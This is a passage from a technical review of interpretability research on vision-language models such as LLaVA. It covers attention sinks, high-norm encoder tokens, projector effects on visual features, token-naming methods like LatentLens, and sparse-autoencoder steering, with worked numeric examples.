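| MMStar | Questions that require the image | 46.3 | 46.4 |
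| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 40.9 | 41.3 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| MMBench | General multiple choice | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Average | | 46.2 | 46.2 |

Four scores rose, four fell, and none moved by more than 0.8 points.

The only evidence about heat maps comes from several example images. For each one, Jiang and colleagues show the norms of the encoder's patch tokens next to the language model's attention from the answer to each visual token, averaged over all layers and heads. The high-norm patches appear as bright spots in the language model's attention, and adding the register removes these spots and makes the maps easier to read. In one example, the question is about the man closest to the camera, and the cleaned map suggests that the model picked the wrong person. But Jiang and colleagues didn't score these maps against object masks, so nobody knows how much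 the register improves them on average.

Jiang and colleagues' map is in one respect better evidence than Gong and colleagues' scores on 144 images, because it contains only the language model's attention and not the encoder's. Only the encoder changed, so when a bright spot disappears from the map, the change to the encoder must have altered how the language model distributes its attention.

A cleaner map still doesn't mean that the language model pays more attention to the right object. Suppose a word in the answer spreads its attention like this:

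| | Text | Background patch | Dog | Rest of the image | Dog's share of the attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 6% | 14% | 6/50 = 12% |
| After | 80% | 0% | 6% | 14% | 6/20 = 30% |

The dog becomes much brighter on a map of the image, but it receives 6% of the attention in both cases because all the freed attention goes to the text.

Jiang and colleagues' maps also have the same weakness as Gong and colleagues', because both are averaged over all layers. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in a vision-language model, the early and final layers of the language model attend to nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt.

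### The language model's own sinks

Language models also produce bright spots in attention maps. A token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink, and in text it is often the marker at the start of the sequence. One common explanation is that each head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight goes to a token that has little effect on the output. A sink has little effect if its value vector is short. For example, a sink with 60% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.03 to the head's output, while a token with 10% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.1.

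*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim et al., 2025) found that some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 attract attention from every word, including words unrelated to that part of the image. Inside the language model, these tokens' vectors have extreme values in dimensions 1,415 and 2,533, as does the vector of the start-of-text token. Removing these visual tokens barely changed the model's performance.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that LLaVA-1.5 has a second kind of visual sink, which starts in the encoder. Typically three to five patch tokens per image leave the encoder with a norm above 100, and inside the language model they have extreme values in three other places. Across 1,000 image-question pairs, each of these tokens received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for each sink that arose in the language model and 0.15% for each ordinary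 token.

These numbers confirm that the encoder's artifacts reach the language model, as Jiang and colleagues' pictures suggest. Luo and colleagues found the same link between norm and attention in the other three LVLMs they tested. But the numbers also imply that even if the encoder had no artifacts, LLaVA-1.5 might still have roughly equally strong sinks from its language model.

The link between high norms and attention was weakest in InternVL2.5-4B, where high-norm tokens got about three times as much attention as ordinary ones, compared with seven times in LLaVA. Luo and colleagues think this is because InternVL uses the encoder's last layer, where the high norms are less pronounced. LLaVA uses the second-to-last layer, which its developers chose for accuracy, and this may make its attention maps worse.

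The language model apparently has to learn to treat these tokens as sinks. Luo and colleagues tracked the tokens through the training of a small LVLM with a frozen encoder. While only the projector was being trained, no value in the tokens' vectors stood out, with the largest at about 9. Early in the next stage, when the language model was being trained too, one value reached 44, and it remained the largest for the rest of training. A language model trained with an encoder that has registers might never learn this response, although it could still form sinks of its own.

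In newer models, the language model seems to matter even more. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of these models. Two of them, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, have the same vision encoder but different language models. Visual sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. Some of that difference could come from other changes in training, but the encoder's architecture alone clearly doesn't determine how much attention the sinks receive.

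Zhang and colleagues also found that a visual token becomes a sink in these models because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's text sink. It therefore attracts attention for the same reason the text sink does. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

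They then removed the sinks by changing this one direction in their keys. In the four models with strong sinks and ordinary attention, the results matched the dog example. The freed attention went back to the text sink, and the object received about as much attention as before. Accuracy changed by at most three points. The hottest point in the image had never been on the right object before the change, but afterward it was on the right object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

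The cleaned map is arguably a better explanation even though the model hardly changed. Before the edit, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, so the original map exaggerated their role. The cleaned map also worked better for choosing which part of the image to enlarge for one of these models. Zhang and colleagues missed the relevant object in 10% of cases when they used it, compared with 78% for the original map.

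Researchers disagree about whether redirecting the freed attention improves performance. Kang and colleagues moved it from the sinks to the rest of the image and reported gains on a range of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues forced it onto the image in their models, attention to the right object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

Attention sinks aren't always harmless. In most layers of Gemma-4, a token can attend only to those shortly before it, so the text sink is often too far away and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and preventing them from acting as sinks changed the model's output considerably.

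*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that registers can also become sinks, because they are still tokens in the sequence. Jiang and colleagues avoided this in LLaVA's language model by not passing it the register. Passing it on would let the language model read the stored information, but might only move the spot of high attention from the image to the register.

### Does the language model use what the tokens store?

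Luo and colleagues argue that developers should use the encoder's high-norm tokens instead of removing them. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's tokens, as Darcet and colleagues had done with DINOv2. The classifiers identified the object in 86.5% of images from high-norm tokens and in 51.2% from ordinary tokens. For the brightness of the scene, the figures were 65.3% and 36.1%. But the classifiers were hardly better with high-norm tokens at predicting which quarter of the image the object was in, at 31.0% against 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

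The language model can use the information in high-norm tokens. Luo and colleagues gave it either only these tokens or only the others, and asked it 600 questions from several benchmarks. With only the high-norm tokens, it answered general questions about simple images well. On questions about details in complex images, leaving these tokens out improved its answers.

This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' benchmark scores, which held steady even though the language model did not receive the register. Luo and colleagues consider mathematical reasoning one of the tasks that benefit most from high-norm tokens, so MathVista is a good comparison. The register raised the MathVista score by 0.4 points.

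Both results can be right if the other visual tokens carry the same information as the high-norm ones. A simple question may be answerable from a few high-norm tokens alone, or from the hundreds of others without them. Jiang and colleagues' register also stays in the encoder through its last layer, so the patch tokens can still pick up information from it in the later layers. However, the two groups used different versions of LLaVA, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

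Luo and colleagues tried to use the high-norm tokens in two ways, with mixed success. Moving them to the front of the visual tokens, where all the later ones can attend to them, raised MathVista scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points in four models. They also trained LVLMs with a separate projector for high-norm tokens and a way to choose between them and the other visual tokens. This raised the average score on four benchmarks by up to 5.79 points in a 3-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.21 points in LLaVA-7B.

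If the language model does use these tokens, a bright spot on an empty background may be accurate. Suppose the encoder has stored "cat" in the token for a patch of bare wall, and the language model uses that token to answer which animal is in the picture. A map that highlights the wall correctly shows which token the model used, but it misleads anyone who takes it to show where the evidence was in the photograph. Once the stored information moves to a register that the language model doesn't receive, the model has to get that information from other tokens, perhaps those for the patches that show the cat. The new map may then be easier to understand because the model reaches its answer differently, so it wouldn't explain the original model's answers.

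## What do the projector and language model do to visual features?

The encoder's high-norm tokens visibly affect the language model's attention, but a gain in interpretability can be lost more easily. A sharper heat map of an encoder feature helps only if the answer depends on that feature, and a neuron with a clear name helps only if the projector doesn't mix its signal with many others.

### The gradient of an answer

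Let $s$ be the log-probability that LLaVA gives to "dog" as the next word of its answer. LLaVA computes $s$ from the image $x$ by applying the encoder, the projector and the language model in turn. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, define such models formally in the same way. By the chain rule, the gradient of $s$ with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x s = J_E^\top \, J_P^\top \, g.$$

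$J_E$ is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in its output changes with each pixel. $J_P$ is the projector's Jacobian, and $g$ is the gradient of $s$ with respect to the visual tokens.

Each entry of $u = J_P^\top g$ measures how much the answer depends on one number in the encoder's output. The answer's heat map is therefore a sum of the encoder's own gradient maps, weighted by these entries. Fine-tuning the encoder changes the maps, but the weights come from the projector and the language model. A new encoder may also change the weights, because the later parts receive different tokens, but its training isn't designed to improve the weights.

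For example, an encoder might take a four-pixel image and have two outputs, one for dogs and one for beaches. Fine-tuning would remove the stray gradients from both outputs.

| Encoder output | Pixel 1 (dog) | Pixel 2 (dog) | Pixel 3 (beach) | Pixel 4 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature, original | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Beach feature, original | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Dog feature, fine-tuned | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
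| Beach feature, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the answer depends mostly on the dog feature, with weights of 1 for the dog and 0.2 for the beach, fine-tuning raises the dog's share of the heat from 66% to 83%. If it depends mostly on the beach feature, with the weights reversed, the dog's share falls from 30% to 17%. The new map is cleaner in both cases. In the beach case it scores worse against a mask of the dog, as it should, because LLaVA would be guessing "dog" from the beach however clean the encoder's features were.

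Adversarial fine-tuning also targets the Jacobian of the final embedding from the class token, whereas the weights $u$ in LLaVA-1.5 apply to the 589,824 numbers in the layer-23 patch tokens. These tokens become more stable under attack, but nobody has measured whether gradients become sparser in the directions that LLaVA's answers depend on.

The combined heat map may not be sparse even if the map for each patch token is. The projector processes each patch token separately, so the combined map is a sum of 576 maps, one per token. If each map highlights 1% of the pixels and 100 tokens matter equally, the combined map can cover the whole image.

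### Concepts without their own neuron

A projector can mix the cat and car neurons while keeping all their information, as the sum-and-difference example showed. It could also rotate the cat neuron $a$ and the car neuron $b$, so that it outputs $y_1 = 0.8a - 0.6b$ and $y_2 = 0.6a + 0.8b$.

| Image shows | $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A car | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
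| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across these four images, $a$ has a correlation of 1 with cats and 0 with cars. The best name for $y_2$ is "car", with a correlation of 0.8, but $y_2$ also has a correlation of 0.6 with cats. A cat alone activates it three quarters as strongly as a car alone. A linear readout still recovers both concepts exactly, since $0.8y_1 + 0.6y_2 = a$ and $-0.6y_1 + 0.8y_2 = b$.

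With more features, a projector output may not match any one of them closely enough to be named after it. If an output mixes 1,024 independent features of equal strength in equal proportions, its correlation with each one is 1/32, or about 0.03. The language model can still use all of them, because its layers start by multiplying each token by weight matrices, which are linear readouts. Training therefore doesn't favor projectors that keep one concept per output.

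A rotation can therefore erase the interpretability gain from adversarial fine-tuning if the fine-tuning only aligns concepts with single neurons. If it instead reduces superposition, so that the directions for different concepts overlap less, the gain remains after a rotation because rotations preserve angles. CLIP-Dissect scores can't distinguish these two cases. To look for concepts after the projector, researchers need methods that compare whole vectors instead of single units.

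### Putting names to visual tokens

An early method of this kind, the logit lens, takes a token's vector from any layer of the language model and multiplies it by the output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next word. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the vector. Neo and colleagues (2025) used it to check how well visual tokens represent the object in their own patch at each layer. With this method, visual tokens in most models look unreadable in the early layers and readable in later ones, which makes it seem as if the language model gradually translates the image into words.

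Krojer and colleagues reached a different conclusion with LatentLens, which works like this:

1. Pass about three million short descriptions of image regions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model. Store the vectors of their words from eight layers.
2. Take a visual token from any layer and find the five stored vectors that point in the most similar direction, whichever layer they come from.
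3. Show GPT-5 the five words and the image, with the patch marked. The token counts as interpretable if at least one word fits.

They built nine models from three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, another encoder trained with text) and three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3). They trained only the projector, using detailed captions. With LatentLens, 60% to 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer in almost all the models, although the share fell to about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo models. With the logit lens, the share was below 25% in the early layers of all nine models. In later layers, it rose to between 60% and 80% with OLMo but stayed low in three of the other models. The table gives the average percentage of interpretable tokens across layers for four of the encoder and language model pairs.

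| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8 | 74.3 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3 | 72.3 |

The methods give different results for early layers because they compare the tokens with different things. The logit lens compares every layer with the output vocabulary, which suits vectors near the end of the network. But Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model most resemble words from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, after the model has combined those words with their context. In most of the nine models, the visual tokens then changed little. Their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while the similarity for text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. So the content is present from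 the start in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect, and the later rise in logit lens results is better explained by a change in form than by new content.

The logit lens also tends to predict a next word instead of describing the current one. For a patch with the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

The LatentLens percentages come from a generous test, because only one of five words has to be suitable, and that word may describe something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 84.4% of 1,020 cases. A projector that had barely begun training scored about 12%, which is a rough estimate of the score to expect by chance.

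The same encoder can produce visual tokens that are easy or hard to name, depending on what the projector learned to do. Krojer and colleagues trained a projector between CLIP and OLMo while keeping the encoder fixed. The share of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers, rose from 11.7% after 100 steps to 75.1% after 6,000. They also trained a projector to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was. Interpretability fell by 34.2 points from its usual 72.3%, and the names still found for tokens were mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background". Replacing the usual three-layer projector with a single matrix made almost no difference.

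DINOv2 was trained without text, yet its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. Captions produced with DINOv2 were much worse, with an average quality score of 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for the other two, so a token that can be named isn't necessarily useful. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the names they found affected the models' answers.

### Tokens with nothing to name

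LatentLens found names for only 55% to 62% of the tokens in LLaVA-1.5, on average over its layers. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, suggest a reason. They grouped visual tokens by similarity as they entered the language model and found three kinds:

- Sink tokens are nearly identical in every image, and include the encoder's high-norm tokens.
- Dead tokens also look much the same in every image, but attract little attention. They make up about 30% of the total.
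- Alive tokens, about 60% of the total, carry content specific to the image.

To test these labels, Fan and colleagues removed each kind from LLaVA-1.5's input.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Sink | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |
| Dead | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Alive, as many as there are dead ones | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 |

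Removing the dead tokens did not harm the model and helped it locate objects. The share of alive tokens is close to the share that LatentLens could name, so the tokens it could not name may mostly be the sink and dead ones. Nobody has checked this token by token, but Krojer and colleagues did see two separate groups of tokens in some of their CLIP-based models, one with high similarity to text and one with low similarity.

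Dead tokens are one part of the problem that a better encoder could fix. They first become distinct from other tokens around layer 21 of CLIP, two layers before LLaVA takes its input. An encoder with fewer dead tokens would give the language model more tokens with nameable content. Fan and colleagues tested only ordinary encoders, so it isn't known whether adversarial fine-tuning reduces the number of dead tokens.

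Fan and colleagues argue that sinks carry no real information about the image, because their average vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. Luo and colleagues, however, could usually identify the object from high-norm tokens alone. Vectors this similar can still carry different information. For example, (100, 10, 0) and (100, 0, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but a linear classifier could easily tell them apart by their last two numbers. The pruning results show that LLaVA doesn't need the sinks on these benchmarks, which is compatible with both findings.

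Fan and colleagues also report a far lower share of nameable tokens than LatentLens does. They compared each token inside an object's bounding box with the language model's input vocabulary. The object's label was among the five nearest words for only about 2% of these tokens at the input and about 10% after layer 7. This test is much stricter. A patch of a dog's ear whose nearest words were "fur" and "brown" would fail it but pass the test with GPT-5. Some tokens in the box may also show background rather than the object.

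A single name can also leave out much of a token's content. Fan and colleagues made images with an object small enough to fit in one patch. The model recognised six objects, and for five of them it also got the colour and the number right. A token labelled "bus" may therefore also carry "yellow" and "one", and an answer could depend on any of these.

The language model seems to do little to the visual tokens for many questions. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA so that the visual tokens skipped the first few layers, and its average score rose from 52.7 to 53.3 when they entered at layer 5. This supports the finding that visual tokens already resemble middle-layer representations of words. In another version, they prevented visual tokens from attending to one another inside the language model. Scores on general questions stayed at 58.7, but scores for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2.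 For general questions, the encoder and projector had apparently already done most of the visual processing, so a change to the encoder is more likely to show up in the units that matter. For questions about location, the language model computes some of the necessary visual information itself.

### Lost, rearranged or ignored

A concept that seems to vanish after the encoder may be gone, or it may be present in a different form. Li and colleagues tried to measure the loss at the projector. For each image, they found the $k$ most similar images before and after projection and computed the overlap:

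$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

LLaVA's projector does more than rotate the visual features. A pure rotation keeps all distances, so every image would keep the same nearest neighbours. In LLaVA, the share of neighbours that stayed the same after projection was never above 61.6%, even with 100 neighbours.

A low overlap doesn't prove that information was lost, though. Let image A be at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), so that B is closest to A. If a projector multiplies the first coordinate by 4, B moves to (4, 0) and C becomes the closest. A's nearest neighbour has changed, but dividing the first coordinate by 4 recovers the original positions.

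Li and colleagues searched photographs of birds for other pictures of the same species, using the vectors from before and after the projector. The table gives the overlap between each image's 100 nearest neighbours in the two sets of vectors, and the percentage of searches that found the same species among the five nearest images.

| Model | Overlap | Before projector | After projector |
|---|---|---|---|
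| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.74 | 26.44 |

Almost all the nearest neighbours of Qwen2.5-VL's visual features changed after the projector, yet search performance more than doubled. Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, which may be why the features are most usefully arranged only after the projector. For LLaVA and Idefics2, search got worse. This hurts any method that compares vectors by distance, but a language model may be less affected because it can weight directions differently.

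Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the original patch tokens from the visual tokens, and recorded where in the image it failed. They report that large errors in the relevant regions reliably predict which questions a model struggles with. In one example, LLaVA misread a number, and several patches showing the answer had large errors. But a large error shows only that this particular network couldn't recover the token. Small print may be hard for both the reconstruction network and LLaVA even if the projector preserved all the information.

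How much information the projector has to discard depends on its design. LLaVA's projector maps each patch's vector to a longer one, so it doesn't have to discard any. Idefics2 uses attention over the whole image to compress 576 patch tokens into 64, so its visual tokens no longer correspond to individual patches. A heat map over those tokens would need an extra step to trace them back to the patches, regardless of the encoder.

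In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) followed individual concepts through whole models. They made simulated street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a bicycle was heading. For every layer of five small models, two of which were versions of the same model, they trained linear classifiers (probes) to tell the scenes apart. They rescaled accuracy so that 0% means chance and 100% means perfect, so with two options, an accuracy of 95% becomes 90%.

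Theodoridis and colleagues could easily detect the presence of a nearby pedestrian from the middle of the encoder to the end of the language model. They also tested whether a probe could identify which of a truck's blinkers was on. When they averaged all the patch tokens, the probe scored close to zero throughout the encoder. At short distances, its score then jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the probe scored about 85% and 73% in the encoders of the two best models. The encoder therefore represented the blinker's side in the arrangement of the patch tokens rather than in any single token. The language model converted that arrangement into a direction in its own activations, so inspecting named neurons in the encoder would miss the concept used to produce the answer.

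In two models, the counting probes did slightly worse at the projector and then recovered in the language model. The image reaches the language model only through the projector, so the probes could not have recovered if the projector had destroyed the information. The dip must therefore reflect a change in the information's form, much as with the rotated cats and cars.

Orientation was harder to detect. When a pedestrian was nearby, a probe could tell to some extent which way they were facing from the middle layers of some encoders, but no model represented this clearly in its language model. In InternVL3.5, much of the decline in the probe's performance occurred at the projector. Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure when a probe can't find the information needed to answer at the end of the model, and a cognitive failure when a probe can find it but the model still answers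 wrongly. A more interpretable encoder may help to diagnose perceptual failures. It is of little help with cognitive failures, which arise from how the language model relates the visual information to the words of the question.

Earlier work suggests that this neglect of visual information is common. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu et al., 2025) found that vision-language models do worse than their own encoders on several visual tasks, even though the information remains accessible in the projector and the language model. They also cite Kaduri and colleagues (2025), who found that the last token, which produces the answer, attends mainly to text. Visual information seems to reach it through the words of the question. An attention map from the answer directly to the image would miss this route, however interpretable the encoder was.

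### Teaching the projector to use existing names

If the projector influences names this much, developers could train it directly for interpretability. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, with a method called VISTA. It uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on a language model's text activations, and whose features have labels.

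VISTA freezes the encoder and the language model and trains a one-matrix projector with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. In the other term, $e^l$ is a visual token's vector at layer $l$ of the language model, $\text{SAE}_l(e^l)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $M$ is a set of layers, here the first five. The autoencoder learned only from text, so it reconstructs a visual token well only if the token's vector resembles a combination of features that also occur in text. The projector therefore learns to express images in features that already have names.

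Kravets and colleagues measured how often at least one of the three most active features matched something in the image. For DINOv2 with a small Gemma model, VISTA roughly tripled this rate on average, which shows that names for visual units can improve greatly without any change to the encoder. With ordinary training, the rate rose in Gemma's later layers but stayed low throughout Llama 3.1.

The encoder mattered much more for where the named features appeared. For features that matched an object in the image, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the most active visual token lay inside the object's box. They also steered the models by subtracting a feature such as "cat" from the tokens in that box, or by adding another such as "dog". A language model then scored the new description from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the object had changed without any invented details. The table compares ordinary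 training with VISTA for three encoders, all with the small Gemma model. I-JEPA learned from images alone, by predicting missing parts.

| Encoder | Features in the right place (VISTA) | Removing an object, ordinary → VISTA | Replacing an object, ordinary → VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |

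With DINOv2, steering the named visual units changed the answer as expected, which is some of the best evidence that such units can have a causal role in an LVLM. With CLIP, VISTA made steering slightly worse, because changing the tokens that covered a cat in the image often didn't change whether the model mentioned a cat.

Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image rather than an accurate description of each patch. High-norm tokens could contribute, but they can't fully explain it, because DINOv2 has them too. The language model also has some influence. With a larger Gemma model, CLIP's features were in the right place 64.2% of the time, while DINOv2's stayed above 91% with all three language models.

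This seems to contradict LatentLens, in which most of the words for CLIP's tokens described the token's own patch. But Krojer and colleagues sampled patches at random, while Kravets and colleagues looked only at the token where a feature was strongest. Both results would follow if a few of CLIP's tokens hold a strong summary of the image and the rest describe their own patches.

VISTA's effect on ordinary performance varied. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in an image, the score with CLIP fell from 80.2 to 75.1 with the small Gemma model but rose from 76.5 to 79.6 with Llama 3.1. Kravets and colleagues suggest that CLIP-like encoders might localise features better if developers added a training objective for individual patches. Gong and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning has no such objective, so it may sharpen CLIP's heat maps but still leave information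 about a cat stored in the token for a patch of empty wall.

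## Do nameable encoder features steer the larger model's answers?

Steering tests whether a large vision-language model's answers depend on a feature, since the feature's name describes only when it is active. VISTA's steering tests used features of the language model and a specially trained projector. Editing the encoder's features in an unmodified LLaVA tests the unit claim more directly.

### Editing one feature of an image

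Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained an SAE on patch tokens from the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. The tokens came from layer 22 in their numbering, which seems to start from zero and would make it the layer that LLaVA reads. The SAE rewrites the 1,024 numbers of each token as 65,536 features, with about 20 active at once. They placed the SAE between the encoder and the projector, set one feature, $k$, to a chosen value $\alpha$ in every patch token, and passed the reconstructed tokens to the projector.

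The SAE's decoder is linear, so the edit adds a multiple of one fixed vector $d_k$ to each reconstructed token $\hat v_i$:

$$\hat v_i' = \hat v_i + (\alpha - a_i^k)\,d_k,$$

where $a_i^k$ is the feature's original activation. If that was 0 and $\alpha$ is 100, the token moves by $100\,d_k$.

In one example, LLaVA was given a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As a feature that is active for pencils was raised, the poem picked up attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. Pushing a feature below zero could also remove objects from a description. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering a knife feature made LLaVA mistake the knives for wooden utensils and then leave them out, though it still described the board and the strawberries.

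To measure the effect over many features, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in one word, with $\alpha$ set to 100. They used CLIP to compare each answer with the 16 images that most activate the feature. For reference, they also compared ImageNet pictures with their correct class names and with random ones.

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Picture and a random class name | 0.185 |
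| White image, answer without steering | 0.212 |
| White image, answer with steering | 0.259 |
| Picture and its correct class name | 0.283 |

In a white-image test of 1,000 features, steering moved the answers from about 28% to 76% of the way between a random name and a correct one. Real photographs gave a comparable result, with similarity rising from 0.211 to 0.263, but that test covered only ten features.

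So the projector and language model can respond to an encoder feature that nobody trained them to recognise, but that doesn't mean LLaVA normally relies on it. A photograph of a pencil would activate the pencil feature in some patch tokens, whereas the edit sets it to 100 in all of them. Negative values are also unnatural, because SAE features are normally zero or positive. Setting the knife feature to zero would better test whether the word "knives" depended on it.

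### Does each feature stand for one concept?

Pach and colleagues also introduced a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. For each pair of images $n$ and $m$, DINOv2 supplies a similarity $s_{nm}$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m},$$

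where $\tilde a_n$ is the activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. But a feature that is active only for koalas would then score almost zero on a large set of images, and the paper reports 0.9 for such a feature.

Suppose two pictures of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.

| Image | Activation of feature A | Activation of feature B |
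|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parrot 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ruler | 0 | 1 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 |

For feature A, only the pair of parrots has any weight, so the score is 0.8. For feature B, the pair of parrots has a weight of 0.5 and the two parrot-ruler pairs have weights of 1 and 0.5, so the score is $0.5 \times 0.8 / 2 = 0.2$.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 images, each made up of the images that most activate one neuron, and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 such questions, the majority of three answers matched the score 79.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two neurons' scores were less than 0.1 apart to 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

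In layer 22, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.83 with an SAE no wider than the layer and 1.00 with one 64 times as wide. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the score favours units that are usually at zero. Suppose a neuron ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for most images. After rescaling, most images have an activation of about 0.5, and the many pairs of ordinary images outweigh the few pairs that activate the neuron strongly, so it would score low even if its top 16 images all showed koalas.

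Sparser SAEs also reproduce CLIP's activations less accurately. For the last layer, an SAE with 20 active features reproduced 66.8% of the variance in the activations, and one with 50 reproduced 74.9%, but its features were less monosemantic. All these scores come from SAEs trained on the class token, whereas the SAE used to steer LLaVA was trained on patch tokens.

### Well-named features often steer badly

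In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with the same design and measured how well each of its 65,536 features could be named and how well each steered LLaVA.

They measured interpretability by each feature's CLIP-Dissect score with a list of 1,197 visual concepts. To measure steerability, they fixed the feature at a high value in every token, gave LLaVA a white image and asked it to say what the image showed in exactly one word. They scored the feature by the cosine similarity between LLaVA's answer and the feature's name, using a model that represents the meanings of sentences as vectors. A feature named "bread" scores highly if it makes LLaVA answer "bread", and somewhat lower if the answer is "cake".

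They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all features.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 23,763 (36.26%) | 16,403 (25.03%) |
| High interpretability | 13,022 (19.87%) | 12,348 (18.84%) |

Only about 19% of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, and even those may not work well in absolute terms. Among the features with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the others. A good name is therefore weak evidence that a feature will steer LLaVA. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the test with a version of LLaVA that combines DINOv2 with the language model Gemma 2, where the figures work out to 46% and 42%.

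The test may understate the connection, because a feature can steer LLaVA reliably and still fail if its name is slightly wrong. One feature named "chocolate syrup" made LLaVA answer "cookie". The list of concepts may have lacked a better word for some features. A white image is also an unusual input, and a feature that only modifies objects, such as one for texture, may have nothing to modify.

In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, DINOv2's features steered no better than CLIP's, with an average score of 0.177 against 0.203, although they steered far better than CLIP's with VISTA. The two experiments used different language models and different edits. VISTA edited only the tokens inside an object's box, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues edited every token, so it didn't matter where the encoder had stored the information.

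Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that typically 10–15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable. They used a smaller CLIP encoder and measured CLIP's own output instead of a language model's answer. CLIP assigned each image a probability for every word in a vocabulary of several thousand concepts. They scored each feature by setting it to a high value, averaging the squared changes in these probabilities over the images, and summing over the vocabulary. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

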